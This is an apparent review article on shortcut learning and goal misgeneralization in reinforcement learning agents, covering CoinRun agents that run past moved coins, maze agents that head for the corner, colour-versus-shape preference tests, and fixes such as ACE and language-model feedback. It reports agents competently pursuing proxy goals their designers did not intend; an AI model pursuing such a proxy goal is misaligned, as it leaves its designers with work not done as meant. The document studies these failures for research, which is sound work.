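# Spatial and positional shortcuts in reinforcement learning agents

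## What an agent learns from, and what counts as a shortcut

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If the goal is in the same corner in every training run, the agent can get as much reward by heading for that corner as by looking for the goal. A shortcut is reliance on a cue that predicts success in training but is not part of the task. The cues discussed here are the goal's usual location, its colour, and the layout of the screen or scene around it. They matter for both game-playing agents and robots, although most of the robots discussed below learned by copying demonstrations rather than from reward.

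### Learning from reward

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple maze task. The agent starts each episode, or run of the task, in a new eight-by-eight-cell maze containing a goal object, such as a red cross. At every step it receives an observation, a 128-by-128-pixel colour image of the maze, and picks one of four actions: up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall does nothing. Reaching the cross gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the cross.

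A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. (Many algorithms also multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.) An agent that reaches the cross in six moves collects 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and one that takes thirty moves collects −1.9. These numbers are the agent's only feedback, and they don't show whether the last step was rewarded because of the cross, its redness, or the cell where it stood.

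Most of the game-playing agents in this literature have an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual training algorithm, PPO. It alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it, and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion (often a fifth) in one round.

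The policy is a neural network, usually a convolutional one. Its input is the picture as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid, each of which responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of yellow. Each filter produces a new grid, called a channel, whose values record how strongly the pattern appears at each place. Further layers do the same to the channels before them, so later channels respond to larger, more complex patterns. A dense layer then combines all the values in the last channels, with a separate weight for each, so the same pattern can affect the output differently at the top right than at the bottom left. The network outputs one probability per action. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), whose game experiments come up repeatedly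 below, the actor and the critic share their convolutional layers.

### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the robot policies discussed below learn by imitation, without a reward. People record demonstrations, each a sequence of observations paired with the operator's actions. Training then fits a network to these pairs so that it gives a high probability to the demonstrated action for each observation. Many recent policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, describe the common design, in which a pretrained vision-language model encodes the images and words, and either the same network or a separate "action expert" turns the result into actions.

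Agents can learn shortcuts from both demonstrations and reward, but the misleading correlations arise differently. A set of demonstrations is complete before training begins, and its accidental correlations come from the people who collected it, who may have filmed one task from the left and another from the right. An agent that learns from reward collects its own data, and the data change as its policy changes. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, point out that the agent can therefore create a correlation that the environment does not impose. Once an agent in a maze always takes the upper corridor to one goal and the lower corridor to another, its position predicts which goal is correct, and it no longer needs the signal it originally used to choose. They call this policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts it with earlier work on confounding in imitation learning,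 where the agent plays no active part in forming the correlation.

For imitation, one can work out how little it costs to ignore the instruction. *APT* (2026) does this for VLAs. Suppose that the image nearly gives the instruction away, so that the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, H(instruction | image), is at most some small ε. Then the instruction cannot reduce the uncertainty about the action by more than ε either:

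I(action; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image) ≤ ε.

The lowest training loss achievable from images alone is therefore at most ε higher than the lowest achievable from images and words together. With two instructions, and images that each point to one of them with 99 per cent certainty, ε is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the images gave no hint. When ε is small, an agent can take the shortcut of ignoring the words with little increase in loss. Whether training produces such an agent also depends on the network and the optimiser.

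### Random levels, and what they leave in place

An agent that trains in a single maze can memorise the moves, which is easier than learning to find the goal. The standard remedy is procedural generation, in which a program uses random numbers to build each level, such as a maze layout with its start and goal positions. A fixed sequence of moves that solves one level then fails in nearly all the others.

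*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, the best-known suite of such environments. It consists of 16 small video games, all with 64 × 64 pixel images and 15 possible actions. Depending on the game, the generator varies the layout, the artwork and backgrounds, and where and when objects appear. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms to collect a coin. Researchers typically train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others from the same generator. This method works well for finding out whether an agent has learned a relevant skill or approximately memorised particular trajectories, which is what Cobbe and colleagues wanted to know.

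Randomising levels removes only the regularities in the features that vary. CoinRun's generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles, but the player always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. Training on more levels doesn't help, because these positions are the same in every level, including the unseen test levels. A high test score therefore doesn't show whether the agent has learned to get the coin or to run to the right.

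Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with a toy problem in image classification. The task is to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A classifier can solve it using shape, location or, because the moons are smaller, the number of white pixels. All three rules give the same answers on more pictures of this kind, so telling them apart requires out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning situations that differ systematically from those in training, such as stars in the moons' corners.

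### A formal definition

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a version that one can calculate with. They treat an observation as the product of many factors: object positions, instruction, camera angle, background and so on. Let u stand for the factors that determine the right action, and v for all the rest. Training offers an opening for a shortcut when

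p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v)

over the training data, that is, when u and v are not independent and v helps to predict u. The policy has taken the opening when its choice of action depends on v and not on u alone.

Suppose half of a robot's demonstrations show task A from the left and the other half show task B from the right. The probability that a demonstration shows task A from the left is then 0.5, but it would be 0.25 if task and camera angle were independent. A policy trained on these data can pick the right task every time from the camera angle, without using the instruction.

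For location cues, the statistical dependence appears when the scene is described from the agent's position. If the cheese is always in the top right corner, its fixed coordinates are constant, and a constant is statistically independent of everything, so the inequality seems to fail in a case it should cover. Now let u be the direction from the mouse to the cheese, and v the direction from the mouse to the corner. Both change as the mouse moves, and they are identical throughout training.

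The definition also assumes that someone decides which factors belong in u. Camera angle is an easy case, but colour is harder. If the reward always came from a red cross, an agent that later prefers a red ring to a black cross is following colour rather than shape, and nothing in the reward determined which of the two was the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Calling a colour preference a shortcut is therefore partly a statement about what the designer intended.

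### Wrong goal or lost competence

Langosco and colleagues consider a policy that has only ever travelled from one fixed start to one fixed goal in a grid of cells. If the goal is then moved, the policy may still go to the old location. This is goal misgeneralization: the agent acts competently but pursues a proxy goal, which differs from the true goal (what the agent is rewarded for) but earned nearly the same reward in training. If the agent instead starts somewhere new, it may move at random because it has only memorised a path, which is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization because diversity makes capability failures less likely, and an agent needs robust skills to pursue the wrong goal competently.

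The formal criterion for goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of a recorded path. The first is that the path came from an agent optimising some reward function, and the path's probability is averaged over many candidate functions. The second is that it came from a "device", a fixed rule from input to action with no aim, and the probability is averaged over many such rules. The case counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the agent explanation. This calculation is feasible in a small grid but soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the video games researchers judge by watching where the agent goes.

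Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the true goal in the new situation, meaning that it could achieve it after a little extra tuning. The two definitions can give different results for an agent that walks competently to the corner but cannot detect the cheese. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, whereas for Shah and colleagues it depends on how quickly the agent could learn to detect cheese. Both definitions concern behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the network need not contain any internal representation of a goal.

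Shortcuts and goal misgeneralization overlap but are not the same. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write that work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions, such as "go to the corner", while other work emphasizes shortcut policies. An agent that times its jumps by the score display relies on a shortcut, but if it falls into a pit once the display is gone, that is a capability failure and not evidence of a different goal. The reward is not at fault in either shortcut learning or goal misgeneralization, unlike in reward misspecification, where an agent scores highly on a reward that its designers wrote badly.

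### The crossed test

Finding out which cue a policy follows requires breaking the pairing that held in training. A crossed test combines the cue of one task with the goal or instruction of another. In the notation of Gerigk and colleagues, training contains the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B), where T is the instructed task and Z the visual cue paired with it, and the test uses (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). Given instruction A and cue B, a policy that follows the instruction attempts task A, and a policy that relies on the shortcut attempts task B. The shortcut rate is the share of all crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task that matches the cue. An episode cannot count as both a success and a shortcut, but it can be neither, so the success and shortcut rates can add up to less than 100 per cent.

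Robot experiments can do the crossing in two ways, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses both. The first swaps the requested object with another and keeps the instruction, so the wrong object sits where the arm used to find the right one. The second keeps the scene and changes the instruction to one for a different object in it. The object nearest the gripper when it first closes counts as the policy's choice. Even a correct choice can be ambiguous, because each task in the benchmark places its requested object at one of two fixed positions, and a swap may move the object to a position the arm learned to reach in other tasks. The stricter of the two scoring rules excludes such reaches.

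The idea predates its use on robots. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested image classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the surface texture of another. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) generalized the design. In a table with three colours as rows and three shapes as columns, training uses only the three cells on the diagonal, where each colour has its own shape and either cue gives the right label. The label the network then gives an object from one of the other six cells shows which cue the network relies on. Over the whole table, a network that uses only colour gets every colour label right and a third of the shape labels, those on the diagonal.

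Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the image version of the test for reasons that also apply to agents. If one cue is harder to see than the other, the result reflects visibility rather than preference. Ratios can also mislead, because a classifier that gets the shape right 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent has the same ratio as one with 80 and 20. An agent that reaches the old corner in 8 mazes out of 100 and the cheese in 2 has that ratio too, but it usually reaches neither. Brown and Young, who place two objects in each test maze, also record the episodes in which the agent reaches neither.

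A crossed test also distinguishes only between cues that the experimenter varies independently. If the experimenter moves the coin in CoinRun and the agent still runs to the end of the level, the agent may be moving right or heading for the wall there. Langosco and colleagues raise both possibilities, and deciding between them requires another test in which moving right no longer leads to the wall.

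## Agents that go to the goal's old location

Langosco and colleagues published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2022, and two of them concern position. One agent learned to run to the right end of a level, where the coin had always been, and another learned to go to the top-right corner of a maze, where the cheese had always been. Both games came from Procgen, with slightly modified level generators, and neither agent was given a level with the goal elsewhere until the test.

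### The moved coin

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. Touching it gave the only reward in the game, worth 10, and ended the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained a convolutional network with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 of these levels. For the test, they changed the level generator to place the coin at a random reachable spot and left the rest of the game unchanged.

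The agent still jumped over chasms and dodged enemies, but it generally went past the coin and on to the end of the level. Training runs with different random seeds gave the same result. To distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal, the researchers counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, which they measured on the kind of level used in training, and counted reaching the end but missing a moved coin as goal misgeneralization.

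Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that has a memory of earlier frames. They also used almost 100 million training levels, about a thousand times as many as before. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each, the agent on average still typically ignored a coin placed in the middle of the level and went to the end. The result therefore doesn't depend on PPO, the lack of a memory or a shortage of levels. These averages are better evidence than the well-known video clips of agents running past coins, which Shah and colleagues describe as cherry-picked.

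### Coins collected by accident

An agent has to pass the coin's horizontal position to reach the right end, and it often bumps into the coin on the way, so a coin count alone is hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, which is the rate to expect from a policy that can play the game but ignores the coin. Their agent missed the real coin slightly less often than this baseline, even when the coin had never moved in training, so seeing the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own agent and found that it earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible. They concluded that the agent was hitting coins at random as it ran.

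In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline, a script that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels without looking at the screen. A normally trained agent, tested on 50,000 levels with moved coins, collected it in 59.13 per cent. With that many levels, chance variation accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference, so the agent really was slightly better than the script. But the script runs into monsters and lava, which the agent had learned to avoid, and Armstrong and colleagues think this plausibly explains the whole gap. In one level they watched, the agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

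The invisible coin is the better baseline for testing whether the coin affects the agent's behavior, because it hides the goal but keeps the agent's skill at the game. The script removes that skill as well.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, ran a policy that chooses uniformly at random among the 15 actions on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the far end and the game on its easy setting. It averaged 3.28 out of 10, which means it reached the coin in about a third of the episodes without any skill. Scores also depend on how an agent selects actions, since the same trained networks averaged 5.72 when they sampled actions from their probabilities and 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari trained these networks for only 8 million steps, and the difference should shrink as a policy puts more of its probability on one action. Still,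 coin rates from different studies are not comparable unless the difficulty, the coin placement and the rule for choosing actions all match.

### Moving right or going to the wall

Langosco and colleagues call "move right" a directional proxy, and "go to the end wall" or "go to the corner" a location proxy. In CoinRun, they examined the critic and the actor separately and found one kind of proxy in each.

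The critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level. In a test on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, it predicted much more future reward at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects a network's output, also highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

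To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through it, while an agent following a direction should carry on. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and carried on through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and the agent then walked away from that spot.

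This is possible because the critic only guides training, and the actor works alone in the test. In a normal level, every useful step to the right is also a step towards the wall, and the episode ends at the coin. The actor could therefore learn to go right while the critic learned to assign high value to positions near the wall, and training would never reveal the difference, even though the two share their convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to learn some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They add that an actor might misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The critic's output is therefore an unreliable guide to what the actor will do.

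### The corner of the maze

The maze experiment follows a proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Procgen's Maze normally puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the top-right corner during training and let it appear anywhere during testing. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Reaching the top-right corner of a maze takes more skill than running right in CoinRun. Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. The route to the corner often leads left or down for a while, and an agent that just preferred up and right would get stuck in dead ends. The maze agent had to find its way through layouts it had never seen, which is why its behaviour looks so much like the pursuit of a goal. But the corner is also the cell furthest up and to the right, so the test can't distinguish an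 agent that goes to that cell from one that goes as far up and right as the walls allow. A maze that continued beyond the old corner could distinguish them, much as the permeable wall did in CoinRun.

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the task as a simple grid world called Cheese in the Corner, with the top-left corner as the goal's usual location. Standard training on randomly generated levels again produced agents that went to the corner, so the effect does not depend on Procgen's artwork or on the corner used in the original task. The researchers also measured how well agents reached the corner, to distinguish agents that had learned the wrong goal from agents that were bad at mazes.

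### A place or a memorised route

An agent that ends up at the goal's old location might be replaying a route rather than seeking that location. The formal criterion for goal misgeneralization compares an "agent" explanation of a path with a "device" explanation, so it should be able to distinguish the two cases. Langosco and colleagues tested the criterion in a 20-by-20 grid.

The paths come from rules written to imitate four kinds of behaviour, not from trained networks. Each path begins at a random cell. In the normal case, the goal is in its usual place and the path is the shortest one to it. In the misgeneralizing case, the goal has moved, but the path is the shortest one to its old location. In the robust case, the goal has also moved, and the path is the shortest one to its new location. For the capability failure, the rule imitates a policy that has learned only one route, from one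 fixed start to the goal. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows to the end.

Under the agent explanation, the path came from something trying to reach one particular target. The candidates are each accessible cell and the current position of the true goal, all equally likely in advance. For each candidate, the calculation assumes mostly correct steps and some random ones, and averages over all possible shares of random steps. Under the device explanation, the path came from a fixed rule that responds only to what lies directly ahead (an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal). The calculation averages over all such rules and again allows for random steps. Probabilities of whole paths are tiny, so the table gives their negative logarithms, and a smaller number means a better explanation.

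| Behaviour | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the goal's old location, the two explanations differ by 15.9 in natural log probability, so the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation. The difference is this large because a shortest path has every turn in the right place. Those turns follow from assuming the right target cell, but a rule that uses only the next cell gets them right mostly by luck. Random wandering is improbable under both explanations, though slightly less so under the device explanation.

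The criterion separates place-seeking from a half-remembered route, at least in idealised examples of each. The answer is less obvious for the CoinRun agent, on which nobody can run the same calculation. "Press right, and jump when something is in the way" is close to a device in this sense. Armstrong and colleagues' blind script is certainly a device, and it collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent. The argument for calling the CoinRun agent goal-directed depends on how well it handles obstacles in new levels. The maze agent is the clearer example because it finds different routes to the same place.

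The definition also doesn't specify how low the test reward must be. This hardly matters in the maze, but it does in CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin still gets it more than half the time.

### Whether the agent registers the moved coin

If an agent becomes less certain when it sees a coin somewhere it never saw one in training, such as the middle of a level, it could stop and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the action.

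Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask an expert for help whenever its action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty, which they measured in five ways. All five measures raised the score, but the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and by then it had already made its mistake. The researchers next used an anomaly detector, a separate network that flags inputs unlike those in training. The detector worked better on the agent's internal activations than on the raw image, but neither version clearly beat asking at random moments. Random asking also did significantly better than all five uncertainty measures. The researchers suspect that random requests help because many come early, while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

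To find out what information was missing, they trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. These controllers are no use in practice because they need access to the test conditions, but they show what is achievable. The controller that received the screen image switched to the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the ordinary agent's internal activations. It switched to the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

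Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The activations came from late in the network, so earlier layers could still carry information about the coin, and the controller may have relied on ledges because they were easier to use. Their interpretation does fit the agent's behaviour, since any information the network retains about a moved coin has little influence on its actions or its uncertainty.

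### Is the coin the right answer?

In training, "get the coin" and "get to the right end" earn the same reward in every level. An agent that learns to run right has arguably made no mistake, because nothing in its training favored getting the coin over reaching the right end.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that CoinRun and Maze leave the link between situations and reward underspecified, and that misgeneralization is then unavoidable unless the algorithm's inductive biases happen to match the designer's intention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this by calling a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy can earn clearly less than pursuing the true goal, so training there can correct it. All levels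 of CoinRun with a fixed coin are non-distinguishing.

The reward function still applies in the test levels, where it gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for touching the wall. But the agent had no access to the designer's code. Calling its behaviour misgeneralization means comparing it with what the designer intended.

Despite this objection, the experiments are informative because they show which of several equally rewarded goals training actually produces. The agent might instead have gone for the coin, or behaved erratically once the coin was out of place. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post summarising a discussion at a summer school, notes that the agent could also have learned to pick up the coin and then go to the end of the level. The post suggests that training produces "go to the end" instead because a network can encode it with fewer parameters,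 but this is a guess, and the post reports no experiment to test it.

Brown and Young found evidence that agents' choices can be consistent even when the training objective does not require it. They placed maze agents in front of pairs of objects that the agents had never had to choose between. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The study concerns colours and shapes, not positions, but it supports asking what an agent will do in a new situation without first deciding what it should do.

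The objection also assumes that an agent must pursue only one goal. In most CoinRun levels, an agent that allowed for both goals could collect the coin on its way to the end with very little extra effort, but the trained agent runs past the coin. Perhaps nobody should expect PPO to produce such caution, since an agent gains nothing from it if the coin is at the end of every training level. But ambiguous training data doesn't make the result acceptable to a designer who wanted the coin, and the designer has to produce this caution some other way.

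The objection does apply to claims about frequency. The researchers built these environments so that the cue and the goal would always coincide, and Shah and colleagues say that their own deliberately designed examples show little about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. Even small departures from the perfect correlation can change what the agent learns.

### Choosing between two candidate goals

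Training levels may not show which goal is right, so Armstrong and colleagues also use unlabelled test levels and a single human answer. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, and they describe it only in outline. It is one of the diversification methods, which train several models on the same data, push them to rely on different features, and then choose the most suitable one.

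The ACE agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where it learned which situations paid a reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, mainly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for reaching the coin. It could then show a person two pictures, each of a situation that one candidate rated highly, and get one bit of information by asking which was right. With the coin candidate selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward instead of the real one.

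The ACE agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent and 55.50 per cent for the blind script. A "prudent" version, which never received the human answer, maximised the average of the two candidate rewards, so it pursued both goals without knowing which one was intended. It collected the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

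Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement, referring to the margin over the blind script, which rose from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. The ACE agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It's hard to say how many of those failures come from the difficulty of the game without a comparison with an agent that trained on moved coins with the true reward. The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven, since ACE saw levels with moved coins and trained on them before the test. The method shows that the agent doesn't need rewards from the new levels if it has pictures of them and someone to say which of two goals was meant.

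### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) studied the maze agent and replaced the human with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. They considered the case where the designer cannot change the training levels or cannot obtain the true reward in new ones. During training, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner, and they repeated the experiment with regions of size 1 to 10. Size 1 is the original experiment, with the cheese always in the corner.

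The researchers trained the agent normally for two thirds of its 75 million steps, then paused and gave GPT-4 some of the agent's paths as text. They asked how the agent might fail elsewhere, and in 80 per cent of queries GPT-4 answered that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. Following GPT-4's suggestion, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded 158 paths. They formed 1,800 pairs of these paths, matched for maze size, and asked GPT-4 which path in each pair was better. Because GPT-4 tended to choose the second path, they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

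These preferences served to train a reward model, a separate network that assigns a reward R to each step. The model predicts that GPT-4 will prefer path 1 to path 2 with probability

exp(ΣR₁) / (exp(ΣR₁) + exp(ΣR₂)),

where ΣR₁ and ΣR₂ are the total rewards along the two paths. Training adjusts R until these predictions fit the recorded preferences. The resulting model was cautious. It recognised only about half of the clear preferences in a validation set, but when it did pick a winner it was right at least 95 per cent of the time. The agent then completed its training in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's own reward.

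For seven of the ten region sizes, the agent went on to score higher than an agent trained throughout on the normal reward when both were tested in mazes with the cheese anywhere. For the other three, the two agents were level. The gain was largest at region size 4 and shrank for larger regions, where the ordinary agent was already learning to find the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory describe one agent of each kind for each setting, so some of the smaller differences could be chance variation between training runs.

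GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of a sample of 50 mazes, and those it solved all needed three moves or fewer. But it judged correctly in 77 per cent of 100 cases whether a given path reached the cheese. The researchers find this promising for supervision, because a supervisor that can't do a task may still be able to judge whether another system has done it.

At region size 1, the feedback made no difference. The reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese in many places, so it could penalise an agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. But the agent finished its training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so the penalty never applied. Nait El Barj and Sautory conclude that the agent will keep confusing the corner with the cheese unless the training levels or the network change. ACE avoided this problem in CoinRun by continuing to train its agent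 on levels where the coin had moved.

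## Agents that identify the goal by its colour or shape

If the goal appears in a new place in every training level, an agent can't rely on its location and has to recognise it by sight, using its colour, its shape or both. Langosco and colleagues tested which of these an agent uses by training a second maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then putting it in mazes that each contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where the only route to the gem led through the red line), though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

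The result suggests that the agent was looking for something yellow, but the test favoured the gem in two ways. Langosco and colleagues left out mazes where the line lay on the only route to the gem, and they don't mention leaving out mazes where the gem lay on the only route to the line. In the second kind, an agent heading for the line would have taken the gem anyway. Such mazes can't explain much of the result, because an agent with no preference would take the gem 89 per cent of the time only if the gem blocked the way in more than three quarters of the mazes.

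Visibility is the bigger problem, because the game shrinks its 512 × 512 picture to 64 × 64 pixels for the agent, so a cell in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at 100 random levels and found that the line disappeared in about half of them and the gem in only a fifth. The objects that remained visible were one to four pixels in size. An agent with no preference that heads for whichever object it can see, and guesses when it sees both or neither, would take the gem about 65 per cent of the time.

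### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without these problems. It always has 5 × 5 cells and no dead ends, so the agent can reach either object without crossing the other. The redrawn lines and gems have pure colours and stay visible at the agent's resolution. Training takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so the researchers could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

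They measured preference as the share of 1,000 test mazes in which an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a line steps on an invisible object before reaching it about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference. They measured competence by mean episode length, which is about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random.

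The first agent they trained on the yellow line again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Some agents lost their competence when the line was blue.

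The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), pure red is (255, 0, 0) and pure green is (0, 255, 0). An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and it receives the same reward in each case.

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line against a maze's black background, because both have the value 0 in that channel. It goes to the yellow gem, which has the value 255, and so appears to prefer colour. A green line also has the value 255 and looks exactly like the training goal in this channel, so the agent chooses it over the gem and appears to prefer shape. An agent that uses only the red channel does the opposite, choosing the red line over the gem and the gem over the green line. Shape still matters in this account, because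 only shape distinguishes the green line from the gem in the green channel.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the gem did so much better against the red line than against the green one because of the game's background textures. The textures' colours are unevenly distributed over the three channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red and a green line, and many had no strong preference. Which channel an agent uses seems to depend largely on the seed.

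If this is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally do, but the first preference accounts for only 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain the behaviour of agents trained on a red line. On a black background, a red line appears in only the red channel, so they expected all these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. Instead, about half of the 100 agents pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. Results from other tests hint that agents trained on red may avoid green and blue objects, perhaps because they mistake them for walls. The green component of yellow might then make some of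 them avoid the yellow line, but no experiment tests this.

The researchers also trained a larger sample of 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 different choices. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when choosing between two lines that each had only one colour channel. Each choice was tested in 1,000 mazes, too many for a strong preference to arise by chance, so these are real differences between agents. The researchers would probably have missed them if they had trained only a handful of agents.

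### Training on one goal and then another

In May 2026, Brown and Young published a study with a much wider range of objects. The training goals were red, blue or black crosses, plus signs, diamonds or rings. The tests added the colour green and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, for a total of 24 objects. There were 276 test environments, one for every possible pair of these objects. Each agent trained on either one goal or two in succession, sometimes with a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and the predictive model described below uses data from 298.

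The preference scores mentioned earlier work like chess ratings. An agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

where V_A and V_B are the objects' scores, so a lead of 400 points makes A ten times as likely a choice as B. "Neither object" competes as well and has a score of 0. An object with a negative score is therefore one that the agent would more often ignore than pursue, and most objects had negative scores. The 89.73 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs leaves out near-ties, where the agent's two rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

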